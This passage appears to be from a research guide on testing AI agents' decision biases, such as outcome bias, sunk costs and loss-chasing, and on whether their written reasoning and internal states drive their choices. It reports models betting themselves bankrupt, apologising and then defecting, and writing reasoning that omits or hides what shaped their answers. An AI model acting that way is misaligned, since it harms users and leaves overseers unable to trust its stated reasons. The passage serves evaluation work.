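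The same failure lowers a tool's success rate more when the record is short. If the better tool had succeeded in 4 runs out of 5 and the other in 3 out of 5, two more failures would lower the better tool's rate to 4 out of 7 (57%), below the other tool's 60%.

A failure can also mean that the tool has broken. Say there was a 2% chance that it had developed a fault that makes every run fail. After one failure, that chance rises to

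0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.16) = 11%

and the tool's chance of working tonight falls to about 75%, still better than 60%. After two failures in a row, the chance of a fault is 44%, the tool's chance of working is 47%, and the agent should switch. Switching after a single failure makes sense only if the initial chance of a fault was above about 6%. A tester who wants to count such a switch as an error therefore has to rule out lasting faults in the prompt, or give their probability.

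### Crossing decisions with luck

Most tests of outcome bias are modeled on Baron and Hershey's bypass case, in which people judged the decision to operate more harshly when the patient died. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a version in which people rated the decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the stated risk of death was 8% in the first case and 2% in the second.

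Baron and Hershey kept the risk the same and varied only how the decision turned out. An agent that gave every decision the same rating would show no outcome bias but would be useless as a judge, so the tester should also vary the quality of the decision. In the lunch example, going without a marquee is the better choice when the chance of rain is 10% and the worse one when it is 60%.

| The agent booked no marquee | It stayed dry | It rained |
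|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of rain | Good decision, good luck | Good decision, bad luck |
| 60% chance of rain | Bad decision, good luck | Bad decision, bad luck |

A sound judge rates the top row higher than the bottom row and rates both cells in a row the same. If the ratings were 2 and 0.5 in the top row and −0.5 and −2 in the bottom row, the forecast would account for an average difference of 2.5 points and luck for 1.5.

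The agent's next choice matters more than its ratings. After each of the four cases, the tester can ask it to plan another lunch with a 20% chance of rain, where a marquee costs £120 and going without one costs £80 on average. The agent should go without the marquee every time. The test also needs a case in which past results are informative, such as one where it has rained all five times a forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain. An agent that ignores all results would pass the first four cases and fail this one.

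Studies of people often ask for a rating before the outcome and another after it, a design that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises. A model that can see its first rating may repeat it for consistency, so it is safer to collect each rating in a fresh session. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses separate prompts to measure hindsight in probability estimates. One prompt asks for a forecast without giving the outcome. Two others disclose the outcome and ask the model to reconstruct a forecast, but only one of them tells it to set the outcome aside. Comparing the three forecasts shows whether that instruction helps.

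Famous historical decisions make poor test cases because a model may remember the outcomes. *HindsightBench* (2026) audited 15 models for this problem, and its main score changed with the numerical precision at which a model ran. Testers should therefore audit the version users will get. Invented cases avoid the memory problem but not hindsight bias. Nakayashiki cites a replication by Almeida and colleagues (2024) in which knowing the outcome affected language models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than people's.

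### Lessons written after bad luck

Many agents write themselves a lesson after each run and read it before the next one. Nakayashiki used the crossed design to test whether bad luck in one run affects later runs through these lessons. The experiment had 256 invented office tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Each had at least 180 past runs, so no single result could change which was better.

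A scripted previous run used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a brief error. Each of 11 models then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system with one instruction for successes and another for failures. A fresh session of the same model saw the full log, the previous result and one note, and named the tool it would call first. The table shows how often it named the worse tool, averaged over the models. The last two columns show the results with attempted remedies.

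| Previous run | Irrelevant note | Lesson from that run | Lesson, with a reminder about luck | Lesson, with one instruction for all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better tool failed | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The lesson written after a chance failure made agents choose the worse tool more often only when the previous run was also reported as a failure. When the previous run had succeeded, agents given the same lesson chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases.

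In half of the tasks, the prompt said that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the rest. Some switches in the second group were defensible, but models with an irrelevant note saw the same record and almost never switched. The 4.2-point effect is an error, because the prompt had said that failures were independent.

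Lucky successes had no comparable effect. When the worse tool had happened to work, agents chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, they require the lesson writer to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes there was a mistake. After a lucky success, the information in the log still favors the better tool. Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation. The scripts also differed in that the scripted agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one.

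Results varied widely across models. After a run with the better tool, GPT-6.1 Sol and two of the Claude models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) always stayed with it, whether they saw the lesson or the irrelevant note. With the lesson from a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%. Reading the lessons would not have shown which models were at risk. Of the lessons that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a chance failure, 67% mentioned the worse tool, but the model never acted on them. None of Grok 4.7's lessons mentioned it, yet that model still chose the worse tool 10.5% of the time. In three printed examples where the lesson changed the choice, it recommended switching tools after an error within a run, and the model reading it applied that advice to the first call of the next run.

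Both remedies changed the instructions for writing lessons. The first added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand and not to treat a single outcome as proof. It eliminated the problem in Gemini 3.8 Flash (from 12.5% to 0%) but hardly helped Qwen 3.8 Max (33.1%). The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. It cut Qwen's rate to 6.6%. Neither remedy helped Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

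The remedies might also stop a model from learning that a tool really has broken. The experiment couldn't test for this because every failure in it was temporary. A tester who adopts either remedy should add tasks where the error message reports a permanent change, such as a closed account, and the right response is to switch. The experiment also lacked a control note that records the failure without giving advice, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice.

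If each lesson affected only the next run, the harm would be modest. A tool that succeeds 87% of the time fails in about 13 of 100 runs, so a model with Qwen's rate would start with the wrong tool in about five of the 100 runs. Lessons that stay in memory could do more harm, but the experiment didn't let them accumulate. Detecting a rise from 0.4% to 11.6% takes about 70 runs per condition, and detecting a rise of 4 points takes more than 200.

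### The two-step task

Psychologists use the two-step task to find out whether someone uses results to plan or just repeats choices that were rewarded. In the usual version, the player chooses between two rockets. Rocket 1 flies to planet A 70% of the time and to planet B 30% of the time, and rocket 2 does the reverse. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

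Suppose the player takes rocket 1, lands on planet B, which is the rare route, and finds treasure. The treasure is good news about planet B. If the player now puts the chance of treasure at 60% there and 50% on planet A, the two rockets are worth

rocket 1: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

rocket 2: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

A planner therefore switches to rocket 2, even though rocket 1 has just led to treasure. A repeater takes rocket 1 again because it attributes the treasure to that rocket.

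| What happened | Planner's next rocket | Repeater's next rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, treasure | Same | Same |
| Common route, nothing | Other | Other |
| Rare route, treasure | Other | Same |
| Rare route, nothing | Same | Other |

Only rounds with a rare route, which make up 30% of the game, distinguish the two patterns. People show a mixture of both. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) ran 200 simulated games with GPT-3 and found the planner's pattern. *CogBench* (2024) then made the task one of its standard measures, called "model-basedness".

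Success at the task is weak evidence of planning, because a rule that involves no forecasting, "keep the rocket after a common win or a rare loss, and otherwise switch", produces every choice in the planner's column. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of that rule, because the task is famous. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) found the planner's pattern in a neural network trained by trial and error on a version of the task, but the choices alone don't show whether such a network plans or has learned the rule.

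*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to Centaur, a language model trained on millions of human choices and proposed by its developers as a model of human thinking. Five ordinary language models given information about the task's structure predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that matching human choices doesn't show that a model reaches them in a human way. A mixture of planner and repeater may be too simple a description even of people. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) searched automatically for formulas to describe the choices of 548 people and found some that fitted clearly better than the standard mixture of the two.

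The task is more informative if the tester announces halfway through that planet B has run out of treasure. An agent that plans should take rocket 1 on the next round, whatever happened on the last one. The rule in the table doesn't cover this case, so an agent that follows it will carry on as before. The tester should also replace the rocket story with an unfamiliar one, such as two couriers who usually serve different warehouses.

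### Decks with hidden payoffs

The Iowa Gambling Task is often described as a test of foresight. A player draws cards from four decks without knowing what is in them. Decks A and B pay more per card, but their penalties make the player lose money in the long run, while decks C and D pay less per card but leave the player with a net gain.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and 120 people on a reworded version. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, and improved faster. By the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from C and D, while three models preferred D, where penalties are rarer but larger, and two preferred C. When the researchers fitted a learning formula to the choices, every model had a higher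 learning rate than people, and four of the five reacted more strongly to losses.

These scores aren't evidence of foresight, because players can't foresee any outcomes at the start. Suppose each card in a bad deck pays 100 but has a 10% chance of a 1,250 penalty, while each card in a good deck pays 50 and has a 10% chance of a 250 penalty. Drawing ten cards loses 250 on average from the bad deck and gains 250 from the good one. But the first five cards from the bad deck have a 59% chance of showing no penalty, and an agent that has seen none could reasonably prefer that deck. Later, an agent can do well just by averaging past payoffs. A low score could come from poor memory, too little exploration, a dislike of frequent penalties or neglect of long-run consequences.

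The remedy is to run the task twice, once with the decks' contents printed in the prompt and once with them hidden. Errors in the printed version reflect how the agent weighs known consequences, and any extra errors in the hidden version come from learning. Li and colleagues ran one game with known odds, in which players could count the red and blue boxes and bet on which colour hid a coin. All five models nearly always bet on the more common colour. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% of what they had whatever the odds, while people staked little at 6 to 4 and much more at 9 to 1. If a right guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, larger bets on the more common colour give a higher average result at any of these odds, though few people would want an agent to take such risks with their savings.

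### The pull of the latest result

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) compared how GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people learned over 100 rounds of choices. After each choice, they also saw what the rejected option would have paid. In one task, option A always paid 0, while option B paid 1 in 90% of rounds and lost 10 in the rest, for an average of −0.1. Both the models and the people mostly chose B, as if the rare loss hardly mattered.

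The models differed from people in how their choices changed from round to round. The models avoided B right after a loss of 10, but most of that reaction was gone one round later. On average across four tasks, 78% to 91% of the models' choices matched those of a player who always picks the option with the highest payoff in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices. The pattern persisted when every prompt included the full history.

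In each round of another task, either A gave 6 or B gave 9, with equal chances, and the other gave nothing. B therefore averages 4.5 per round and A averages 3. A player who always picks the option that won the last round chooses B only half the time and averages 3.75, compared with 4.5 for always choosing B. Three of the four model set-ups chose B in 50% to 53% of rounds, and people did so in 65%.

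*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured performance regret in repeated choices and games. This is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option, chosen in hindsight and kept throughout. An agent learns well by this measure if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, for example from 10 after 100 rounds to 100 after 10,000, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. In the task with payoffs of 6 and 9, a player who follows the last result has an average regret of 0.75 per round however long it plays, or 75 after 100 rounds. Models of the time, including GPT-4, often met the standard, but the paper also reported simple cases in which GPT-4 did not. A game in which the better option alternates every round is a good check for an agent that follows the last result, because the agent will be wrong every time, while sticking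 with either option would be right half the time.

Recent results should get more weight in a changing environment, and Horowitz and Plonsky didn't tell the players that the payoffs were stable. A tester can give the agent the same history twice, stating once that the odds never change and once that they may change at any moment. An agent that reacts equally strongly to recent results in both versions isn't using that information.

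Two other studies from 2024 are worth knowing for their designs, though the models are long out of date. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3 play slot machines and estimated how far each result moved its valuation of a machine:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

The model's learning rate was 0.87 for results better than expected and 0.10 for worse ones. If a machine pays 0.50 or nothing and has a starting value of 0.25, one win raises its value to 0.47 and a loss then lowers it only to 0.42, even though the two results average 0.25. When the model also saw the result of the machine it hadn't chosen, it learned more about that machine from results that were worse than expected. Both tendencies favour the choice already made. The asymmetry disappeared for results of choices the model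 hadn't made freely.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, showed that the wording of a history can affect a model's choices as much as its content. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B learned about eight slot machines in fixed pairs, always seeing both payoffs, and then chose between new pairings. GPT-4 Turbo tended to favour the better machine from an original pair, even over a machine that paid $3 more. The bias grew in both models when each line of the history stated the comparison, such as one machine paying "4 dollars more than" the other. With these comparisons, Llama chose a machine paying about $33 over one paying about $18 in only 6 of 30 runs. Asking the models to estimate each machine's payoff before choosing removed the bias. An agent's log should therefore record what each option paid, not how much better the alternative would have been.

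It is unclear how much of this applies to current models. In Nakayashiki's experiment, models given an irrelevant note named the worse tool in 0.4% of cases after the better one had failed and in 0.1% after it had succeeded, so the latest result alone had little effect on their choices. But their log contained totals, such as 202 of 240, while Horowitz and Plonsky's models had to add up a list of separate results. Haomiaomiao Wang, Tomás Ward and Lili Zhang reported uneven weighting of good and bad outcomes again in 2026. A tester should use raw histories if the agent sees them in its actual work.

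### Money already spent

Sunk costs are losses that no later choice can recover, so they should not affect whether to continue a project. Suppose a project needs another 40 to finish. The tester varies the finished project's value from 20 to 60 and tells the agent that the company has already spent either 10 or 400. In both cases, the agent should start recommending completion when the value passes 40. If it starts at 30 when the company has spent 400, it is giving weight to a sunk cost. The prompt must state the remaining cost, because otherwise high past spending could reasonably suggest that the project is nearly done.

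Published results disagree on whether language models show the sunk cost effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Malberg and colleagues that models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions sunk costs. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no such effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with a difference of about 35 percentage points in people. Bose tested the textbook scenario and an invented one, each with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. In the study's conformity test, the same model never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer when the prompt didn't mention the original experiment, but did so 83.3% of the time on the textbook version when it was mentioned. Naming an experiment in the prompt may therefore produce the bias being tested, though it did not produce the sunk cost effect.

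People also invest more in a failing choice when they feel responsible for it. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested o4-mini on a classic version of this problem. The model gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done over five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. It gave its first choice $14.4 million on average after good results and $4.7 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had made the first choice, the model gave that division $5.2 million after bad results. Unlike people, the model was slightly less inclined to persist with a failing choice when it had made that choice itself.

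The model may still have been influenced by luck. Five years of results are evidence about a division's prospects, but the experiment can't show whether moving $10 million in response was too much or too little. To find out, the tester would have to specify how well past results predict future ones.

The model escalated in groups and under pressure. Two copies that deliberated as equals escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. In a separate scenario, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and gave it 69% of a new $50 million on average. But the executive also held stock options tied to that division, faced losing the job and had a child's tuition to pay. The options alone were a reason to invest that had nothing to do with past spending, so the scenario is better evidence that a model will play a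 character with a conflict of interest than that it honours sunk costs.

### Chasing losses

Some agents can raise their bets after a loss. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 and a slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so each bet lost 10% on average. The models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. With a fixed stake of $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could stake anything from $5 to $100, the range was 5% to 72%.

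After a single loss, models that set their own stakes raised them by 58% as a share of their remaining money. Part of that rise comes from the smaller balance. A player who loses $10 of $100 and bets $10 again has raised the stake from 10% to 11% of the balance, and the share did rise by 10% when stakes were fixed. The other 48 points are a change in behaviour that the evidence doesn't support, because a loss gives no information if the odds are known and suggests a worse machine, and so a smaller bet, if they are unknown.

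Lee and colleagues then tried to isolate the cause in Llama 3.1 8B. The bankruptcy rate was 2% with a fixed stake of $70, 5% when the model chose a stake once and kept it, and 85% when it could choose again every round. They conclude that the freedom to revise the stake after a loss leads to bankruptcy. The rules may also have contributed to the difference, because a player who loses $70 of $100 can't place another $70 bet, so a fixed stake may have stopped the game before bankruptcy was possible.

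One way to test how a known outcome changes an agent's next bet is to give it $80 in each fresh session, along with a short history that ends in a loss in half of the runs and a win in the other half. Starting money, odds and number of rounds are the same in both groups, so any difference in the next stake is a reaction to the last result. Bankruptcy rates don't isolate this reaction because they also depend on how long the agent plays. On a machine that loses 10% of every bet on average, the agent's expected loss is smallest when it bets nothing, whether it just won or lost.

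## Checking stated reasons and expressed regret against behaviour

An agent may write "I might regret this" before a choice, or write after a bad bet that it is sorry and will be more careful. These statements may have no effect on what it does, so the tester has to check whether the agent would have chosen differently without them.

### Apologies and the next choice

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) compared apologies with the choices that followed them. Two copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers made up the result of the previous round. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, saw whether the other had apologised, and chose whether to cooperate or defect.

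Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both players had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other player had exploited it, then defected even when that player cooperated. In a further experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over part of the other player's penalty. When only one player had defected, apologies with this compensation were followed by mutual cooperation in GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in Claude or Mistral. The models chose whether to apologise, so the cooperation in GPT-5.5 and Gemini may have had another cause. A tester could settle this by sending a prepared apology on the agent's behalf in half of the runs and a neutral message in the rest.

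Apologies are also a weak sign that a model has changed its position. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined models' replies to users who disagreed with them. Models kept their original claim in 58.7% of the replies that contained an apology and in 68.1% of those that didn't. They apologised in 22.5% of replies when the user objected mildly and 42.4% when the user objected strongly, so apologies partly depend on how strongly the user objects.

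Ratings of mood raise the same problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a series of 90 choices between a certain amount and an even gamble. Every two or three rounds, the model rated its happiness from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the results with those of 747 people and fitted this formula to the ratings:

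rating = baseline + sum over past rounds of γ^age × (a × certain payment + b × expected value of the gamble + c × surprise)

Surprise is the gamble's payoff minus its expected value, and γ sets how slowly the influence of past rounds fades. A surprise of 20 points three rounds ago counts as 14.6 points if γ is 0.9, but only 2.5 if γ is 0.5.

Like people, the models gave higher ratings after gains than after losses. Their baseline ratings were higher than people's, and past results affected the later models' ratings for longer. In a separate formula for the choices, GPT-3.5 gave a loss 2.72 times the weight of an equal gain, while GPT-4.1 gave it 0.57 times.

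None of the values fitted to the happiness ratings differed significantly between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 gambled more and gave losses less weight. With 30 sessions per model, small differences in the ratings could have gone undetected. Still, models with similar happiness ratings can choose differently, so the ratings can't replace measuring the choices. To test whether a rating affects the next choice, a tester could show the agent the same past payoffs in every run, with an earlier rating of 20 in half of the runs and 80 in the other half, then compare the choices.

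### Choices with and without a request for reasons

The easiest check doesn't require access to the agent's reasoning. The tester runs the same task with and without a request for reasons and compares how often the agent picks each option. If the agent books the marquee in 40% of runs when it gives only a choice and in 70% when it explains itself first, asking for reasons has changed the decision. Results from one version then don't apply to an agent that will be used in the other.

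*Mind the (DH) Gap!* found that asking for an explanation affected all the commercial models it tested, but conversational models much more than reasoning models. A likely cause is that reasoning models work through the problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Models usually came closer to expected value when they gave a one-sentence explanation than when they gave none or a mathematical one, so longer explanations don't always produce better choices.

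The order also matters. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three open models questions about affordable housing and measured how often their answers matched the ones they gave when asked only for a choice.

| Model | Choice first, then reasons | Reasons first, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

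Reasons that follow a choice can't have caused it, so the middle column shows how much answers change from sampling and prompt wording alone. For Phi-4, these two factors account for most of the change. Phi-4's changes also nearly cancelled out, with an average shift of −0.011, so a tester comparing overall rates would have missed them. Gemma's average shift was −0.356.

Asking a model for reasons can change its answer before it has written any. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) examined moral choices in which reasoning had changed a model's answer. The researchers forced the model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning, to find where the final decision first appeared and where it became stable. They also forced an answer right after the instruction to reason, and counted how often the instruction alone changed it. A tester should include this condition, because otherwise they could mistake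 the effect of the instruction for an effect of the reasons.

### Editing the written reasoning

A change in choice doesn't show which of the written reasons mattered. To find out, the tester edits one sentence of the reasoning and lets the agent continue from there.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines three properties that such tests can measure. Written reasoning is sufficient if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if disturbing it changes the answer. Reasoning can be sufficient without being necessary. If an agent writes "it may rain" before every booking and never otherwise, a reader can predict the choice perfectly. But if the agent still books after the tester deletes the sentence, the decision did not depend on it.

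Suppose an agent planning the lunch writes, "Without a marquee, rain would cost the host £400. I might regret not booking." The tester should edit the prediction and the mention of regret separately. The rates below are invented.

| Edit to the reasoning | Share of runs that book |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Delete an unrelated sentence | 69% |
| Delete "I might regret not booking" | 68% |
| Delete the sentence about the £400 | 52% |
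| Replace it with "If it rains, the host can use the dining room free" | 15% |

In this case the prediction affects the choice, and the mention of regret has no visible effect. Confirming a fall from 70% to 52% takes about 115 runs per version. The tester must discard everything after the edited sentence, because later sentences often repeat what it originally said. The agent may also restate the deleted idea, since the £400 is still in the prompt, so the tester should record how often this happens.

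Replacing a sentence in the reasoning with its opposite usually changes the agent's choice more than deleting it does. But a change after replacement shows only that text in the reasoning can affect the choice, not that the agent's original sentence did. If replacement has a large effect and deletion has none, the agent may have already decided from the prompt but still follow whatever it reads.

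*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models and compared their answers with the answers they gave without it, across 45,000 generations. The inserted text affected the answers, but the models didn't acknowledge its influence. Asking an agent afterwards why it chose an option therefore can't replace testing how edits to its reasoning change its choice.

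### How far written reasoning reflects the decision

Models differ greatly in how much their answers depend on the reasoning they write. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude Opus model, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. In OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but 24% of the time on the sixth, a set of medical questions. Switching reasoning on doesn't guarantee that answers depend more on the written steps. When judging the sentiment of a text, Grok-4 depended less on its steps with reasoning on than with it off.

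Part of the difference may come from the tasks. A capable model can tell whether a film review is positive without writing anything, so removing a step does not hurt its performance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A test on the simple lunch sum may therefore find that the reasoning has no effect, even though the same agent relies on its reasoning to estimate the chance of rain from three days of pressure readings. The tester should edit reasoning on tasks as hard as the agent's real work.

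In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each 30 rounds long, against five kinds of programmed opponent. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured which opponent it thought it faced and whether it would defect. Its belief stabilised 29% to 88% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the opponent, but its choice typically stabilised only at 98%. Changes in belief predicted later changes in choice better than changes in choice predicted later changes in belief.

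One would expect that order if predictions guide choices, but it doesn't prove that they do. Against an opponent that played at random, the model identified the opponent correctly only 26% of the time, yet it gave the best move an average probability of 0.87, because defecting is a good choice when the opponent is unclear. Chaipat and colleagues also deleted single sentences from the model's reasoning, kept the rest of the text, and measured how much the model's word predictions changed in later sentences. This shows whether a sentence affects the reasoning that follows, but not whether deleting it would change the final choice.

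Editing an agent's written reasoning can't test a reason the agent never writes down. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports reasoning that omits important parts of a decision, even when the prompt contains no planted misleading hint. Chaipat and colleagues found traces of ideas such as fear of exploitation or punishment in the model's internal states when the text didn't mention them. To test such reasons, the tester has to work on the internal states.

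### What the regret study measured

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. If the model's weights can be downloaded, a tester can read and change these numbers. A classifier trained on activations, called a probe, can detect whether they carry a particular signal.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for regret in three sizes of Llama 2. They defined regret as a model's explicit expression of regret when it is shown evidence that contradicts misinformation it gave earlier. They used a three-stage dialogue and 1,356 questions.

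1. The model read false evidence and gave a wrong answer.
2. It received a vague hint, along with the question "Do you regret your previous answer?"
3. It read the true evidence, and the prompt asked, "Which previous answer do you regret?"

The prompts thus supplied the word and presupposed the regret. The researchers then compared the model's activations where it had written "regret" with activations from its first answer, which did not contain the word. The best probes distinguished the two with 97% to 99.7% accuracy. But a probe that only detected the word would do equally well. A useful control would be text in which the model writes "regret" about someone else, such as a singer who regrets an album.

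Cui and colleagues also sorted the last layer's neurons into "regret neurons", "non-regret neurons" and "dual neurons". In the largest model, disabling the 557 regret neurons left the probe's accuracy at 99.6%. Disabling the regret and dual neurons together cut it to 49.3%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 99.7%. Cui and colleagues conclude that these neurons have a causal role in expressing regret.

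The experiment's reported effects are all on the probe's accuracy. The regret and dual neurons made up 7,889 of the 8,192 in the layer, and with 96% of its input overwritten, the probe answered "no regret" every time. These results don't show that Llama 2 would have stopped writing "regret" without those neurons, and the study didn't include a later choice that regret could have changed. A useful follow-up would disable the neurons while the model runs, then check both its wording and whether it examines the next piece of evidence more carefully.

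### Changing an internal signal

To test whether an internal signal affects the choice, the tester strengthens or weakens it and lets the agent choose again. A common method is to average the activations over prompts that have some property, such as a 60% chance of rain, and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. The difference is a direction in activation space. The tester then adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering.

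A probe may detect a signal in a model that has no effect on the model's choice. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, distinguishes losses on a bet that is still open from settled losses. People tend to take more risk after losses on open bets. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in the model's activations that separated the two kinds of loss, including on new prompts, and added it at several strengths while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

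The average wager rose by 12 francs at a steering strength of −50 and by 7 at +50, and the median change was zero at every strength. If the direction controlled risk-taking, steering in opposite directions should have moved wagers in opposite directions. Steering also broke the format of many answers, so only about three quarters of the prompts gave usable comparisons.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each loss was open or settled, its accuracy was 52%, close to guessing, and steering it either way lowered accuracy slightly. The steering direction may have poorly captured a distinction the model does use, or the model may not use the distinction at all. Before concluding that a signal doesn't affect choices, a tester should show that steering changes something more closely tied to that signal, such as the agent's stated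 chance of rain.

Lee and colleagues, whose models raised their bets after losses, did manage to change the bets by steering. Steering Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that best indicated how aggressively they were betting had no effect. The researchers then built another direction by subtracting the activations in rounds with unusually low bets from those in rounds with unusually high bets, controlling for the remaining balance. Adding this direction increased the share of the balance that the models bet by more than adding random directions of the same size did. Removing it lowered the share by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma and 5.2 in Llama.

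The researchers tried several groups of layers and kept the one with the largest effect, so the reported effect sizes are probably somewhat overstated. A direction built from bets shows where in the network the model sets its bet, but not why it chose that bet. To test whether a predicted loss or anticipated regret drives a choice, the tester has to build the direction from prompts that differ in the prediction, without using the model's choices.

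An intervention that changes an agent's words can be too weak to change its choices. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) inserted an emotional signal into a model with one billion parameters. At a strength of 0.05, the signal changed how the model described its surroundings, but changing its choices in a simplified gambling task took 0.20. A tester who looked only at the descriptions at 0.05 would have found a change that didn't extend to behaviour.

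### Inducing an emotion by prompt or by steering

*Sparks of Rationality* compared two ways of inducing an emotion in Qwen3-4B. One prompted the model to take on the emotion, and the other added an emotional direction to its activations.

| Emotion and task | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fear, certain sum or gamble | Almost never gambled, whatever the odds | Gambled less, but still responded to the odds |
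| Fear, even bets with a gain and a loss | Rejected every bet | Demanded a larger gain before accepting any loss |
| Sadness, known or unknown odds | Chose known odds slightly more often | Chose known odds less often, especially at high stakes |

Without an induced emotion, the model switched to gambling almost exactly where the expected values crossed. It would therefore take a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. In the paper's example of prompted fear, the model reasons that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. The paper calls this "thinking about emotion", in contrast to the "emotional thinking" that steering produces. A prompted emotion may thus measure how well a model follows instructions. The editing check can help here, by testing whether the caution remains after the sentence about what the user wants is deleted. Steering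 produced more human-like changes than prompting, but they were smaller and less reliable.

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on the Iowa Gambling Task after asking them to imagine a scene that would cause an emotion, without naming the emotion. Each model played in three versions of agent software, with 18 runs per setting. On average, the induced emotion made no significant difference to the results.

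In some settings, anger changed how soon agents settled on one deck, but the direction varied. With the simplest software, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle about 11 rounds earlier (1.29 standard deviations, p = 0.0003). It made gpt-oss-20b settle later, by 0.85 standard deviations. With twelve combinations of model and software, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 46% if the tests are independent. The Qwen result would remain significant after correcting for this, but neither effect reliably led to better or worse choices later. A tester who finds an effect of emotion in one agent shouldn't expect it in another.

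### When steering creates the effect

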